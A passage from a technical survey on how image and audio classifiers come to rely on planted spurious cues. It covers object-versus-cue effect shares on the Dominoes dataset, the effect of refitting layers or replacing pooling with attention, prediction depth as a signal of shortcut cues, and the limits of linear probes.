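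$$\text{object share} = \frac{E_{\text{object}}}{E_{\text{object}} + E_{\text{digit}}}$$

averaged over images. If replacing the object changes the output by 3 and replacing the digit changes it by 1, the share is 75%.

By the same measure, most channels in the last convolutional layer had a share near 50%, so each responded to both halves of the image. At single positions within a channel, however, the share was often close to 0% or 100%. The digit and the object activated the same channels in different places, and pooling then averaged across those places. The table gives the object's share of the effect on the final output.

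| Network | Object share |
|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| Output layer refitted | 81.6% |
| Output layer and last convolutional layer refitted | 85.7% |
| Pooling replaced by attention, then refitted | 95.2% |

In the last row, a small attention module learns which positions to weight, so it can leave out the half with the digit before averaging. When Chew and Wang trained the same kind of module to name the digit instead, the object's share was 6.1%. The frozen convolutional layers evidently held both the object and the digit in usable form, and how the network combined positions determined which one reached the output.

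Refitting can remove the background's influence even when channels mix background and object features. Suppose one pooled unit equals the object feature plus the background feature, and another equals the object feature minus the background feature. Each unit depends equally on both features, but adding the two units cancels the background and leaves twice the object feature. Refitting a linear output layer can find such a combination if enough units mix the features in different proportions and the balanced set is large enough to reveal it. The 81.6% share shows that refitting did not fully achieve this in practice.

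Pooling also seems to matter less when the planted cue surrounds the object. On Waterbirds, replacing pooling with attention raised accuracy on mismatched images only from 73.3% to 74.6%. The same change made almost no difference on coloured handwritten digits, where the planted colour and the digit's shape occupy the same pixels. Dominoes is unusually well suited to selecting positions because its two halves are separate.

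Qiu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about mixing. They found that networks learn the planted and core features with two separate sets of units, and that retraining works by lowering the output weights of the planted set. The planted units remained even after the network had learned the core feature. Most of this work used two-layer networks without pooling. The two features depended on different entries in a list of ones and minus ones, so each unit could specialise in the entries for one feature. A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image and can easily respond to both halves of a domino. Chew and Wang's measurement is therefore more direct evidence about image classifiers, although their detailed analysis covers only one dataset. Both studies found that the planted feature survives in the layers that retraining leaves frozen.

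Starting from a large pretrained network doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, at least for sound. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed target sounds such as coughing with background sounds such as a vacuum cleaner, and tested methods that learn a new class from a few labelled examples. Many of these methods became much less accurate when the backgrounds changed between the examples and the test. This also happened when large pretrained networks supplied the features, so the limited capacity of smaller networks can't explain it. Results may differ for photographs, because a bird and the water behind it occupy different parts of the image, whereas a cough and a vacuum cleaner overlap in the recording.

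### The depth at which a planted cue appears

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, related a network's reliance on a planted cue to prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on an answer. At each layer, a program finds the training images whose activations are most similar to those of the test image and takes a vote among their labels. If $f_k(x)$ is the result at layer $k$, then

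$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) \text{ for all } i > k\}$$

If the vote is "coat" at layer 1, "dress" at layer 2 and "coat" from layer 3 onwards, the prediction depth is 3.

Murali and colleagues measured the average depth for several kinds of small images, then stacked the images in pairs, like dominoes, so that the planted half always matched the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on each combination and tested it with the planted half blanked out. Every task had two classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

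| Planted cue (depth) | Object (depth) | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.50% |
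| Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The network did not use a planted cue that was harder than the object, even though the cue predicted the label perfectly. It relied almost completely on a cue that was clearly easier. The result for the white patch varied by about 20 points between runs, perhaps because the patch and the object are closer in depth.

A network can encode an object even when its accuracy is near 50%. In the pairing of digits with clothing, Kirichenko and colleagues could still read coats and dresses from a network that had not used them in its predictions. They also point out that the network may classify an empty top half as a 1, since a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Blanking out the digit therefore doesn't fully remove its influence.

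How easy a cue is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe images with a white patch in one corner, where which corner it is in reveals the class. A fully connected network learns this shortcut, but a network that processes each section of the image separately and combines the results regardless of position can't use it.

In all of the experiments, a harmful cue showed up within two passes through the training data as a cluster of images with unusually low prediction depth. Validation accuracy did not reveal the cue, because the validation images contained the same correlation. Low depth is only a reason to suspect a harmful cue, since a class that is easy for legitimate reasons would also have low depth.

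Linear probes are less useful for tracing a simple cue through the layers. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment with coloured pictures of clothing that varied how closely the colour matched the label. A probe could read the colour from intermediate layers even when the colour was random and so useless for the task. Hermann and Lampinen could likewise read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Finding a planted colour at some depth is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. The 2026 study also used a measure that takes into account how the network responds to changes in its input, and this measure tracked colour only to the extent that colour predicted the label.
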